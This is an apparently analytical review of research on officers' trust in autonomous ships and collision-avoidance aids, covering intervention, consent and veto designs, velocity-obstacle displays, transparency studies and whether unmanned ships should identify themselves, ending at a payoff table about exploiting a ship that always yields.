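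System Competence correlated with trust at every stage, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.64 (1 is a perfect correlation). Situational Safety was related only to initial trust. Song and colleagues suggest that participants took safety for granted in a controlled experiment. Another possibility is that some participants misread the safety question. It is the only one for which a high score is bad, and people who answer quickly tend to miss such reversals. Because Situational Safety contains only that question, there is no way to tell whether officers judge safety separately from competence or misread the question.

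Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network from the ratings, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The five stages form a chain, so trust at each stage depends directly on trust at the stage before. Age, experience and ship type feed into initial trust, the direction and timing of the turn feed into trust at the decision stage, and the two factors feed into final trust. Ratings of 1 or 2 count as low trust, 3 to 5 as medium and 6 or 7 as high.

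In the network, a starboard turn at standard time gives a 28% chance of high trust during the avoidance manoeuvre, more than any other option. The port turn gives the highest chance of low trust, 33%, which falls to 27% by the end of the encounter. Medium trust is the most likely result in every case. Song and colleagues list early, standard and last-moment starboard turns as all favourable for keeping trust, which gives little support to their hypothesis that early and late turns damage it.

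These percentages are less precise than they look. If all 26 people watched each manoeuvre once, and trust at the previous stage could be low, medium or high, each row of the decision-stage table is based on fewer than nine runs on average. Nobody watched an early or a last-moment port turn. Song and colleagues also did not check the network's predictions against new encounters. They drew an arrow from the manoeuvre to trust at the decision stage, which assumes an effect at that particular stage, although the interaction test had found no evidence for one.

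In the network, a high score for System Competence has the strongest influence on high final trust. This finding is partly circular, because a person who has just said that they can count on the ship to avoid collisions has more or less said that they trust it. It may therefore be of limited use to designers.

### Trust measured in real time and in service

Asking people about their trust while they are supervising avoids the problem of hindsight. In *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) combined a computer simulation of trust with an experiment in which 30 people supervised autonomous ships. Song and colleagues, who collected ratings after the event, contrast their method with this study's real-time measurement. When the automation malfunctioned, participants' trust and their perception of its reliability fell significantly, and they changed how they monitored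 it. Because this drop followed an actual malfunction, it is better evidence that trust responds to performance than a dip in encounters where nothing failed.

In the simulation, early faults did more harm to trust than later faults of the same size. A much simpler rule, invented here for illustration, helps show what that could mean. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Each successful encounter closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and each failure removes 40% of the current trust. The supervisor sees ten encounters, one of which fails.

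| Encounter that goes wrong | Trust after the tenth encounter | Average trust over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Ninth | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Under this rule, an early failure lowers trust more than a late one over the series as a whole, but it leaves time for recovery, so the supervisor finishes with more trust. Recovery depends on the supervisor continuing to see the system succeed. The model by Poornikoo and colleagues includes feedback loops, and a loop could conceivably block recovery if a supervisor who takes over every crossing after an early fault never finds out whether the system would have managed the next one. The finding about early faults comes from the simulation, and the experiment tested only part of the model.

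Ship researchers could copy a method from research on automated cars. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured drivers' trust repeatedly during an automated drive in a simulator. In one of their two studies, the system asked every driver to take over, but only some drivers experienced a malfunction. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the malfunction from the effect of the takeover request. Song and colleagues would have needed a similar comparison, such as a run in which the other ship passed at a safe distance and the autonomous ship had no decision to make.

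Measurements of trust on the water come mostly from passengers. In September and October 2022, the autonomous ferry milliAmpere2 made almost 500 trips over three weeks across a 100-metre channel in Trondheim, Norway, with more than 1,500 passengers. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which the researchers believe was the first of its kind open to the public. They collected data on trust from passengers and safety operators. *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) presents paired questionnaires on how safe, trustworthy and reliable passengers found the ferry. Song and colleagues summarise the trial as showing that trust can vary with perceived reliability and the context of the interaction.

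Passengers are a poor stand-in for officers, because few of them would know which way a give-way ship should turn, and they respond to other things. Petermann, Alsos and colleagues, who studied autonomous ferries from the passenger's side, recommend making the timing of the ferry's behaviour predictable and finding another way to give passengers the information they used to get from the crew. The ferries' safety operators are more like the officers in the simulator, but we can learn little from a short crossing in sheltered water about how they would react to a container ship in the open sea.

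The best evidence on officers in ordinary service is still Aalberg's work on Norwegian ships. According to his thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, officers treat the automation already on board as an extension of their tools. They trust autopilots and similar systems because they remain in control and can switch the systems off, according to an earlier Norwegian SciTech News article on his survey. In 2026, Norwegian SciTech News reported that Aalberg and Kongsvik had found twelve concerns in officers' written comments, including the need for a human override.

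The observers in the simulator experiment had no such switch. That might help explain why their average trust never reached the midpoint of the scale, and why it was lowest when they would most have wanted to take the helm. Researchers could test this by repeating the runs with a working override and seeing whether the dip became smaller.

### Whether trust predicts intervention

A supervisor's trust affects safety mainly through what they do, especially whether they step in when the machine is wrong. Song and colleagues describe low trust as leading to more frequent manual checks, but their participants could not take control or show by their actions when they would have. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a trust rating predicts whether an officer will take over from an autonomous ship in a collision encounter.

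The experiment by Poornikoo and colleagues comes nearest to showing that trust predicts behaviour, since both trust and monitoring changed after the malfunction. But the malfunction could have caused both changes separately. Someone who has just seen a system fail may watch it more closely out of caution, whatever trust rating they would give it. To show prediction, a study would have to expose everyone to the same fault and find that those who trusted the system less beforehand intervened sooner.

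Other researchers record interventions but not trust. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers logged when control passed between human and machine and how quickly operators responded, but did not measure trust. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), researchers at Newcastle University analysed how well 60 seafarers on a simulated watch recognised and diagnosed a failing autopilot.

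Factors other than trust, such as workload and time pressure, also affect how well people intervene. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) had navigators and video gamers intervene from a simulated remote operations centre. Participants did worse when they supervised three ships instead of one, had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, or lacked decision support. The navigators did no better overall than the gamers. A remote operator with three ships and 20 seconds may fail to intervene even while completely distrusting the system, so a study of trust and intervention would have to hold time and workload constant.

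In some recent, very small studies, participants both make a real choice and answer questions about the system. For *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people overrode a real autonomous vessel during a sea trial in a Norwegian harbour, imagining themselves as a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries, and researchers interviewed them about trust. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), Jose, Madsen and colleagues asked four experienced mariners to accept or decline manoeuvres that a collision avoidance system proposed. Samples of four or five cannot establish a relationship between trust and behaviour, though they can reveal what puzzles people about a system.

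The survey by Jirak and colleagues had more participants but gave them no conflict to resolve. Participants mostly disagreed with the statement that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's output. The assistant was always right and most participants had already read the situation correctly, so they had little reason to change their plans, whether or not they trusted the assistant.

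An EU-funded project plans to test how people respond when an autonomous ship makes a bad decision. Evidence on trust under high-risk, real-time conditions at sea is "scarce", according to the project's description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. In a bridge simulator, maritime officers and technically trained people from outside the industry will first navigate by hand, then supervise an autonomous passage that contains one deliberately flawed decision. Some of them will also be trained to calibrate their trust. The researchers hope to derive thresholds for when a person should override the system. If they also ask participants to rate their trust just before the flawed decision, they can see whether those who trusted the system most were the last to overrule it.

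## Accepting, changing or refusing a proposed manoeuvre

When a collision avoidance system proposes a turn, the supervising officer or remote operator can accept it, change it or refuse it. How much time they have and how closely they must watch depend mainly on what the ship will do if they don't respond.

### What happens if nobody answers

Since at least 1978, engineers have graded automation by how much work it leaves to people. That year, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale from manual work to full computer control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how shipping later adopted shorter scales. Four arrangements cover most of the range for a single manoeuvre.

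| Arrangement | If the officer gives no answer | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The system only warns | The ship holds its course | Work out the whole manoeuvre |
| It proposes and waits for consent | The ship holds its course | Check one manoeuvre and approve it |
| It acts unless vetoed | The ship turns when the time runs out | Find any fault before then |
| It acts and reports | The ship has already turned | Notice a bad turn and correct it |

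In the worked encounter, a 30-degree turn to starboard by the crewed ship gives a passing distance of 1.26 nautical miles if it starts at once and 1.10 if it starts three minutes later. An officer who gets only a warning may spend those three minutes working out the geometry. A proposal saves that work, but if the system needs consent before acting, an officer who doesn't answer loses as much distance as one who ignores a warning. If the system acts unless the officer vetoes the proposal, a slow officer loses no distance as long as the proposal is sound. However, the system sets the deadline, and an officer who comes back late from another task may have only seconds left to find a mistake. If the system acts first and reports afterwards, correcting its manoeuvre takes a second turn, which the officer on the other ship may find hard to interpret.

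In the earlier example, the system made 962 sound proposals and 38 unsound ones in 1,000 crossings. Suppose the officer misses one prompt in ten but catches every fault in the proposals they look at. Requiring consent would then keep about 96 sound manoeuvres from starting on time, while allowing only a veto would let the ship carry out about four unsound ones. Consent is safer only if an unsound manoeuvre does more than 25 times as much harm as a late one. That is plausible early in an encounter, when a second alarm can still alert the officer to a missed proposal in time, but much less plausible near the end.

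Whether a system should do nothing without consent also depends on the ship's role. A stand-on ship must at first hold its course, so this default is right for the first few minutes but may be wrong after that.

The four arrangements also make different demands on attention. Having to consent to every manoeuvre keeps the officer involved, but the officer can start approving proposals out of habit. A veto requires no action in most encounters, but the officer still has to follow each one closely enough to object. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar division among remote operators who supervise ships. Some keep evaluating the situation and decide whether to take over, while others stand by until the system asks for help. In their map of remote operations, unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies, and an operator on standby is the least prepared for both.

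### Marking the courses that lead to collision

Many systems don't let the officer change a proposed manoeuvre. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the supervisor could either approve the manoeuvre or take over the ship, so a supervisor who only wanted a bigger turn would have had to steer by hand. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) object in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* that someone who rejects such a proposal has to reanalyse the encounter from the beginning, find another solution and rely on their own experience to judge whether it is safe.

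Huang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of output that a collision avoidance system can show its operator: one safe manoeuvre, the best manoeuvre by the system's own scoring, a list of safe ones, a whole region of safe ones, or every region that leads to a collision. If the system shows only one safe manoeuvre, the operator can only accept it or take over. If it shows every region that leads to a collision, the operator can enter any course and speed and have the system check it. Of the 14 types of algorithm they compared, only the velocity obstacle fully supplied all five outputs.

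A velocity obstacle is the set of courses and speeds that would bring one's own ship too close to another. Let **p** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, **v** its velocity, **u** a velocity that one's own ship might adopt, and R the radius of a safety zone around the other ship. After a time t the distance between the ships will be

|**p** + (**v** − **u**)t|.

Own ship's velocity **u** belongs to the velocity obstacle if it would bring the distance between the ships below R at any future time. On a chart, one can draw two lines from own ship that just touch the edges of the safety zone, a circle of radius R around the other ship. Each line makes an angle of arcsin(R/|**p**|) with the direction of the other ship, where **p** is the other ship's position relative to own ship. If the other ship's velocity is **v**, then **u** is unsafe when the relative velocity **u** − **v**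 points between those lines.

In the worked encounter, the crewed ship has a safety radius of one nautical mile, and the autonomous ship is 3.14 miles away on a bearing of 150.6°. The relative velocity must therefore not point within 18.6° of that bearing, which rules out directions between 132.0° and 169.2°. It now points towards 164.9°, so the officer needs to act. The table shows the effects of some possible orders, again treating every change as instantaneous and assuming that the autonomous ship holds its course and speed.

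| Order to the crewed ship | Passing distance (nautical miles) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100° at 12 knots (no change) | 0.77 | Unsafe |
| 110° at 12 knots | 0.92 | Unsafe |
| 130° at 12 knots | 1.26 | Safe |
| 070° at 12 knots | 0.52 | Unsafe |
| 040° at 12 knots | 1.18 | Safe |
| 100° at 10 knots | 1.07 | Safe |

At 12 knots, every course between about 044° and 115° is unsafe. The usual DCPA figure describes only the ship's current course, whereas the velocity obstacle covers all the alternatives at once. However, it does not assess seamanship. The order to steer 040° passes the check, but this 60-degree turn to port would leave the ships on nearly parallel courses and put off their closest approach for 23 minutes.

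Real ships also take time to turn and slow down, so Huang and colleagues use a generalised version that simulates how the ship would respond to each order. It marks the orders, rather than the velocities, that would lead to a collision with any nearby ship at any future time.

The operator sees the result as a map. Its horizontal axis shows changes of heading and its vertical axis changes of speed, with the ship's present order at the centre. Orders in red areas lead to a collision, and those in blank areas are safe. If the centre lies in a red area, the operator knows that the ship must manoeuvre and which ship is the cause. A red asterisk marks the system's choice. If the course towards the next waypoint is safe, the system takes it. If not, it keeps the present order when that is safe, and otherwise looks for the nearest safe order. This search penalises changes of speed far more than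 turns, because officers usually avoid collisions by turning.

An operator who disagrees with the proposed manoeuvre can pick another point in the blank area of the map, and the ship will follow that order. Picking a point in a red area sets off an alarm. The operator may also see a way out on the map that the system cannot find. To simplify its calculation, the system draws a straight line beside each red area and discards everything beyond it, including some safe orders. In a crowded encounter, it can therefore run out of options while the map still shows blank patches.

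### How Huang and colleagues tested it

The approach comes from Huang's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Human-Machine Interaction in Ship Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The 2020 tests used only computer simulation, with an 88-metre ship and a safety distance of 0.2 nautical miles. With so small a safety distance, the system would not have flagged the crewed ship's original course in the example encounter as unsafe.

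In the main test, the ship was heading north at 10 knots when another approached on a south-westerly course at the same speed. The ship had to give way, and the system proposed a turn to port. Without operator input, it made that turn and avoided the collision. In a second run, the operator entered a turn to starboard. The system accepted it and did not return to its port turn, because port was no longer the nearest safe choice.

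In a third test, several ships running the system automatically headed towards the same point. They chose their manoeuvres in turn and shared their predicted tracks, and all stayed farther apart than the safety distance. The system was designed to make the ships cooperate in this way, and a crewed ship without it could not do so.

The port turn resulted from the system's design, as the automatic mode ignores the COLREGs. Huang and colleagues leave compliance to the operator, arguing that people are better at interpreting the rules. But the system carries out its own choice if the operator enters nothing, so the operator has a veto, and one person's attention is the only safeguard against breaking the rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the operator would have to monitor the system constantly.

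They also suggest that operators could postpone a proposed manoeuvre until it is the only safe one the system can find. That would be a poor way to use the map, because the give-way ship has to act early, and the officer on the other ship would see it doing nothing while it waited.

The simulated ships sometimes turned back and forth because small errors in the prediction moved the edge of the red area, so the same order could look safe one moment and unsafe the next. The ships were somewhat steadier when the system controlled their actual direction of travel instead of their heading, but the problem remained. Huang and colleagues accept that such behaviour might breach the COLREGs. It would also give a supervising officer a proposal that kept changing.

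They report no experiment with recruited operators and leave the question of how people interact with such a system to future work. The map may well be easy to read, but nobody seems to have measured how long an officer takes to find a better point on it, or how often the officer notices an asterisk on the wrong side.

### Showing what the system is doing and why

Displays can be much simpler than a map of velocities. In one simulator experiment, Madsen et al. drew the suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line on a second electronic chart. A line shows the officer where the ship will go, but not which ships the system took into account.

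Researchers here use "transparency" to mean showing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) presented this information in layers on a radar screen. They divided the system's work into gathering information, analysing it and choosing a manoeuvre, then added these steps to the display in reverse order, assuming that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision.

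- **Decision.** The screen shows the planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, the present and next course and speed, and a label such as "GW" for give way.
- **Analysis.** The ship that poses the greatest risk appears in red, and others that affect the manoeuvre in orange. Labels give the type of ship and encounter, and a ring around one's own ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre.
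- **Input.** Every object the system has detected gets a marker and a provisional classification, and a table gives the status of the sensors.

A navigator built 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator to test such displays, and two other navigators checked the situations for realism. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, adds that the information to display was chosen by observing and interviewing 11 navigators.

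In the main experiment of *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted what a collision avoidance system showed them in 16 traffic situations. The traffic was either simple or complex, and the display had four levels of transparency. The researchers measured situation awareness, which means noticing what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

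Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their mental workload did not increase. Complex traffic made everything harder, but a transparent display cancelled its effect on one component of situation awareness, how well navigators understood the situation. However, they took longer to understand the system's decision when the display also showed its reasoning. If there is a deadline for vetoing a manoeuvre, this leaves them less time to refuse it. The task was also to understand the system, so the results don't show whether navigators would decide correctly whether to accept a proposal.

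Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) report less uniform results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Participants preferred the layers of information that helped them predict what would happen, but the added information did not improve all aspects of their situation awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. A display that explains everything may encourage officers to follow the system's assessment of an encounter without forming their own.

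Jose and colleagues instead answered the question an officer is most likely to ask, which is why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. Their system scores each possible manoeuvre on criteria such as collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs and departure from the planned course. It compares its choice with the original route and one alternative, picks the criterion on which its choice improves most, and describes that improvement in nautical terms. In the example encounter, it might explain a 30-degree turn by saying that the ships will pass 1.26 miles apart instead of 0.77.

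By definition, such an explanation uses only criteria on which the proposal does better. The officer would not learn from it that slowing to 10 knots would also keep the ships more than a mile apart and the officer's ship on its planned track. Even if every statement in it were true, the explanation could still be biased towards accepting the proposal.

The four experienced officers in the study watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. All four accepted the first two proposals, and one declined the fourth. Three declined the third, in which two ships were approaching head-on. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from a COLREG rule. They understood the proposal well enough, and a better explanation would not have given them what they wanted.

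The officers rated the explanations as useful but as making it harder to react quickly. One hardly looked at them in the first encounter because the track was self-explanatory, while another expected them to save time when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that officers might do best with explanations on request. This suits officers who are puzzled by a proposal, but not those who find a bad proposal plausible and so have no reason to ask.

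Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. They propose that the display should instead automatically adjust what it explains and when, using real-time estimates of the operator's state, for example from measurements of brain activity. This might reduce overload during a handover, but it would also withhold information when the operator was busiest, based on an estimate that could be wrong. The review does not test the proposed framework.

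### Better judgement or more acceptance

If an explanation makes officers accept more proposals, their judgement may have improved, or they may just be easier to persuade. To tell which, researchers need to include some bad proposals and count acceptances of good and bad ones separately. Jose and colleagues did not say which of their proposals an officer should have declined, and they ran no trials without explanations for comparison.

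In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students steered a ship in a simple online game. In each of 40 scenarios, an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or hold their course. The advice was sometimes bad, and they had eight seconds to respond. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. In the second, 56 students received similar instructions, and half also saw the aid's confidence level for each piece of advice.

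| Group | Followed correct advice to turn | Followed wrong advice to turn |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 72% | 68% |
| Second experiment, no confidence figure | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| Second experiment, confidence figure shown | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The gap between the columns is a better measure of calibration than either column alone. In the first experiment it was only four percentage points, so students barely distinguished good advice from bad. That was still an improvement on an earlier study by the same group, in which the aid did not take the collision rules into account and participants' compliance was 66% with advice to turn and 85% with wrong advice. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but the aid's scoring and the participants were also different, so the comparison cannot show which change helped.

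Showing the aid's confidence did not help. Students who saw it followed more of the wrong advice, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The display may have failed to help partly because its figures made easy and hard problems look much more alike than they were. The aid displayed 65 to 69% confidence on its hardest problems, where it was right only 59% of the time, and 75 to 80% on its easiest, where it was always right.

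Refusing bad advice did not necessarily make the students safer, either. In the second experiment, those who rejected wrong advice passed about 21 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who followed it passed more than 55 pixels away. Advice was classed as wrong by a combined score, so it may have been inefficient without being dangerous. Alternatively, the students who rejected it may have replaced it with something worse. In both cases, an operator who refuses needs help with the next manoeuvre, which the map by Huang and colleagues would provide.

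Students' trust ratings only weakly predicted how often they followed the advice. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation in compliance unexplained. Professional officers might behave differently, particularly when told to turn left across another ship's bow. But a designer who measures only whether an explanation raises trust would learn little about whether officers refuse the right proposals.

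*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, by Jirak and colleagues, describes a survey that ran from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. Respondents imagined being a master whom the officer of the watch had called to the bridge too late. They looked at chart and traffic images and said in their own words what they would do. They saw the assistant's decision, with scores for the importance of speed and rudder, only after they had answered.

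The typical respondent disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but was neutral on whether it was dependable. Respondents found its output easy to understand. However, the questions about explanations measured three different things, so a single score for explanation quality would mean little. Being easy to understand is also an undemanding test when the assistant agrees with what the respondent has already decided.

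In written comments, respondents thought the assistant could give young officers confidence and free up time to consider things the assistant did not know about. They also feared that juniors would never learn to judge traffic for themselves, which is one way overreliance leads to accidents. Some doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of encounters, and several worried about faulty sensors and false satellite positions. One pointed out that faulty input can lead the assistant to make wrong decisions.

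### A fishing boat the system has missed

Suppose the crewed ship in the worked encounter has a decision-support system that proposes turning 30 degrees to starboard, onto 130°. The officer sees a small fishing boat stopped with its nets out, a mile and a half away on that bearing. The system has not detected it. If the ship makes the turn, it will reach the boat in seven and a half minutes.

Every explanation of the turn would be correct but incomplete. The ship would pass 1.26 miles from the autonomous ship, in accordance with Rule 15, and 130° would lie in a blank part of the velocity map. But an object missing from the system's data does not affect its calculations, so the reasons for the turn would look just as good as if the sea were empty.

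The officer first needs to know whether the system has missed the boat or has seen it and plans to turn again before reaching it. In the layered display by van de Merwe and colleagues, only the third and last layer marks every detected object. With only the first two layers, an unmarked boat could be one that the system has detected but considers irrelevant. An officer who guessed wrongly might refuse a sound manoeuvre or accept a dangerous one. Marking every detected object would show at a glance whether the system had seen the boat, and if it had not, the sensor table might show why.

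The officer's deadline for responding depends on whether the ship needs consent to turn or will turn unless the officer vetoes it. If it needs consent, the ship stays on 100° and will pass the boat at three quarters of a mile, so the officer can refuse first and think afterwards. With a veto, the display must show how many seconds remain before the turn, and the officer needs a way to stop the countdown without having to choose another manoeuvre. Pausing for a minute at the start of this encounter reduces the passing distance by only about a twentieth of a mile.

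The officer still has to keep clear of the autonomous ship. If they enter 140° instead, the velocity map will show it as safe, although their ship would pass only a quarter of a mile from the boat. The check is useful only if it includes what the officer has seen, so the officer must be able to mark the boat on the display. A half-mile safety zone around the boat makes all courses between about 111° and 149° unsafe as well, and increases the smallest safe turn to starboard at 12 knots from about 15 degrees to 50. The ship could also stay on its present course and slow to 10 knots, passing 1.07 miles from the autonomous ship and 0.75 miles from the boat, if it can lose the speed soon enough.

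None of the studies of ship displays and proposals described here seems to have put a person in this position. Jose and colleagues assumed that their system had the exact position of every ship. Van de Merwe and colleagues left technical failures out of their traffic situations. The second encounter in the survey by Jirak and colleagues included a fishing boat, but the assistant's advice was correct.

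A remote operator would find it harder than the officer on board to spot the boat, because the operator sees only what the ship sends ashore. If the screen shows only the objects the system has recognised, a boat the system missed will not appear. The operator needs the unprocessed camera and radar pictures next to the system's own, and enough time to compare them.

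## How an officer treats an unmanned ship met at sea

An officer on another ship sees an autonomous ship as a shape on the horizon, lights after dark and an echo on the radar. Unless it sends a radio or data message, its movements are the only clue to what it has detected and what it will do next.

### A turn as a message

In one version of the worked encounter, a human officer commands the stand-on ship and a machine controls the ship that must give way. The machine could turn 30 degrees to starboard at once, or make six turns of five degrees, one a minute. The table shows the passing distance, in nautical miles, that the officer's radar would predict just after each turn.

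| Minutes elapsed | One turn of 30° | Six turns of 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Before any turn | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

With the small turns, the ships pass at a safe distance of 1.11 miles, about as far apart as if the machine had made a single 30-degree turn three minutes late. But each small turn changes the predicted distance by less than a tenth of a mile, which the officer could mistake for scatter in the radar's tracking. A five-degree turn is also hard to see by eye, whereas a 30-degree turn visibly changes the ship's outline or, at night, the spacing of its lights. After two or three minutes, the officer may conclude that the other ship is not giving way and start their own manoeuvre, as Rule 17 allows.

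Crewed ships misread each other in this way too. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) describes an old collision in the English Channel between the ferry St. Germain and a bulk carrier. The ferry was bound for Dover but turned slowly to port because its captain wanted a clearer place to cross the shipping lanes. The bulk carrier's pilot recognised the ferry, assumed that it would cross ahead, and gave way with small turns to starboard. The ferry kept turning to port and the ships collided, killing several passengers. A bold turn by either ship might have shown the other's crew their mistake.

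A large turn can also come so early that an officer on a nearby ship notices it but can't tell what it is for. Porathe points out that a system tracking every ship over a long range might predict a close pass hours before an officer would, and manoeuvre for reasons that nobody on a nearby ship could see.

Officers may find it hard to learn what to expect from autonomous ships in general, because the ships may not behave alike. Lighthouse (2023), a report from a Swedish maritime research centre, describes simulations in which different settings of a collision avoidance algorithm led to different manoeuvres. It warns that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic.

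### What navigators do when told that a ship is unmanned

Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) tested whether navigators decide differently when they know the ship they meet has nobody on board, in *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*. They gave 110 people six encounters: four crossings, one overtaking and one head-on. They randomly described the other ship in each as manned, unmanned or of unknown control. The label did not change which rule applied. Participants read that rule and the expected manoeuvre just before each case, which reduced the effect of differences in what they already knew.

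Participants looked at a static chart and radar image, then reported when they would act, how far they would change course and speed, and where they would end up. In a later stage, 33 people handled similar encounters in a simulator game that recorded their manoeuvres.

In the desktop exercise, the label seemed to influence decisions, but the paper reports a statistically significant influence in a few cases and then describes the results as lacking significance. The pattern was clearer in the simulator, where participants on average kept farther from unmanned and unknown ships than from manned ones, and took longer before passing them. Conceição and colleagues suggest that participants were giving themselves more time and distance to assess an unfamiliar situation. They present these differences as average tracks, without testing whether chance could explain them.

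The half of the participants who were more confident in autonomous ships avoided the other ships in much the same way as the less confident half. Conceição and colleagues measured confidence by averaging six ratings into an index, which came to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings ranged from 2.55 for familiarity to 3.82 for the developers' intentions.

Conceição and colleagues ask why people who trust automation would act differently towards it. The reason may partly be that they don't trust it much, since a score of 3.2 is barely above the midpoint. An officer may also think a machine competent but keep a greater distance because they are unsure when it will turn. Participants treated ships similarly when they didn't know whether a crew or a machine was in control, which fits this explanation because they had no particular machine to distrust.

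The experiment provides limited evidence about merchant shipping, because only five of the 110 people in the desktop exercise worked in it. Another 73 were naval cadets and 30 came from the navy. In the simulator, an even split between the three labels would have left about 11 people for each version of an encounter. Calling a ship "unmanned" may also have suggested to participants that they should treat it differently. Conceição and colleagues found larger differences among people with less training, so experienced officers might react less.

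In a more recent simulator study, *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Baldvinsson, 2025), seven experienced navigators met a ship that departed from established norms at close quarters. All of them thought it was breaking the rules, and their trust in it was generally low. They changed how they manoeuvred from one scenario to the next. Since Baldvinsson asked them about "hypothetical" autonomous ships afterwards, their low trust probably came from the ship's behaviour rather than any belief about who was steering.

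Baldvinsson also found that navigators who spent more time actively manoeuvring reported less effort (a correlation of −0.54, p = 0.045). Acting may have felt easier than watching and wondering. However, a correlation of that size has that p-value only with about 14 observations, so the analysis probably counted two runs by each navigator as if they came from different people, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks.

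### Whether an autonomous ship should identify itself

Most officers seem to want to know when they are meeting an autonomous ship. Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, asked 223 licensed deck officers to compare existing rules with possible amendments for ships with no crew on board. The most popular amendment, which 72.2% preferred to the existing rule, would require these ships to show an all-round light in a colour the COLREGs do not yet use. Of the 169 who chose a colour, 59.8% picked purple and the rest turquoise. Half of all respondents also wanted compulsory separate traffic lanes for these ships.

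Porathe proposes a purple light at the masthead and a letter "A" beside the ship's symbol on radar screens and electronic charts. The letter would arrive through AIS, the system by which ships automatically broadcast their identity, position and course. Porathe argues that machines do not think as people do, but officers can learn to predict a machine that always follows the COLREGs. They might predict it better than a crewed ship, whose officer may misunderstand or break the rules.

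The experiment by Conceição and colleagues suggests another advantage of marking autonomous ships. Participants also kept farther from ships when they did not know who controlled them. If autonomous ships become common and carry no mark, officers will not know who controls any of the ships they meet, and may give all of them extra room. With a mark, officers would give extra room only to the ships that carry it.

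One objection to marking autonomous ships is that officers would give them more room than they need. In busy water, as Porathe notes, turning away from one ship can bring an officer too close to the next. An officer might also hold course longer than usual to test how a marked ship reacts. Many officers surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues thought that autonomous ships should be treated like any other vessel. Hannaford and colleagues point out that officers on other ships would then not need to know which ships were autonomous.

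A mark may also give too little information to be useful. An officer who saw a purple light would know that software was in control, but not which software or how its owner had set it up. If Lighthouse is right about the effect of those settings, two ships with the same light could turn at quite different times. The mark would also have to change whenever control passed between software and people during a voyage, for example on the approach to a port. An officer who had planned around the software's usual behaviour would need to know at once if a remote operator took over during the encounter.

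The rules so far provide little basis for marking a ship as unmanned. An article in Marine Link argues that special lights, shapes and sound signals would require an amendment to the COLREGs, which allow strictly limited exemptions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which relied on a February draft, reports that the MASS Code also keeps to the COLREGs on lights and shapes.

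Adding a status to AIS looks simpler. The list of status codes published by the U.S. Coast Guard includes being at anchor, fishing and sailing, but not autonomous operation, and it reserves code 13 for future use. The list is older than the current technical standard for AIS, *Recommendation M.1371*, which the International Telecommunication Union approved in February 2026.

### Exploiting a ship that always yields

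An officer who knows another ship will always get out of the way has less reason to give way to it. A small game shows when this matters. As in the original encounter, the crewed ship must give way and the autonomous ship stands on. Suppose a ship loses 1 unit by manoeuvring and each ship loses 20 in a near-collision. Each cell of the table gives the officer's payoff first and the autonomous ship's second.

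| | Autonomous ship holds its course | Autonomous ship yields |
|---|---|---|
| Officer gives way | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Officer holds course | −20, −20 | 0, −1 |

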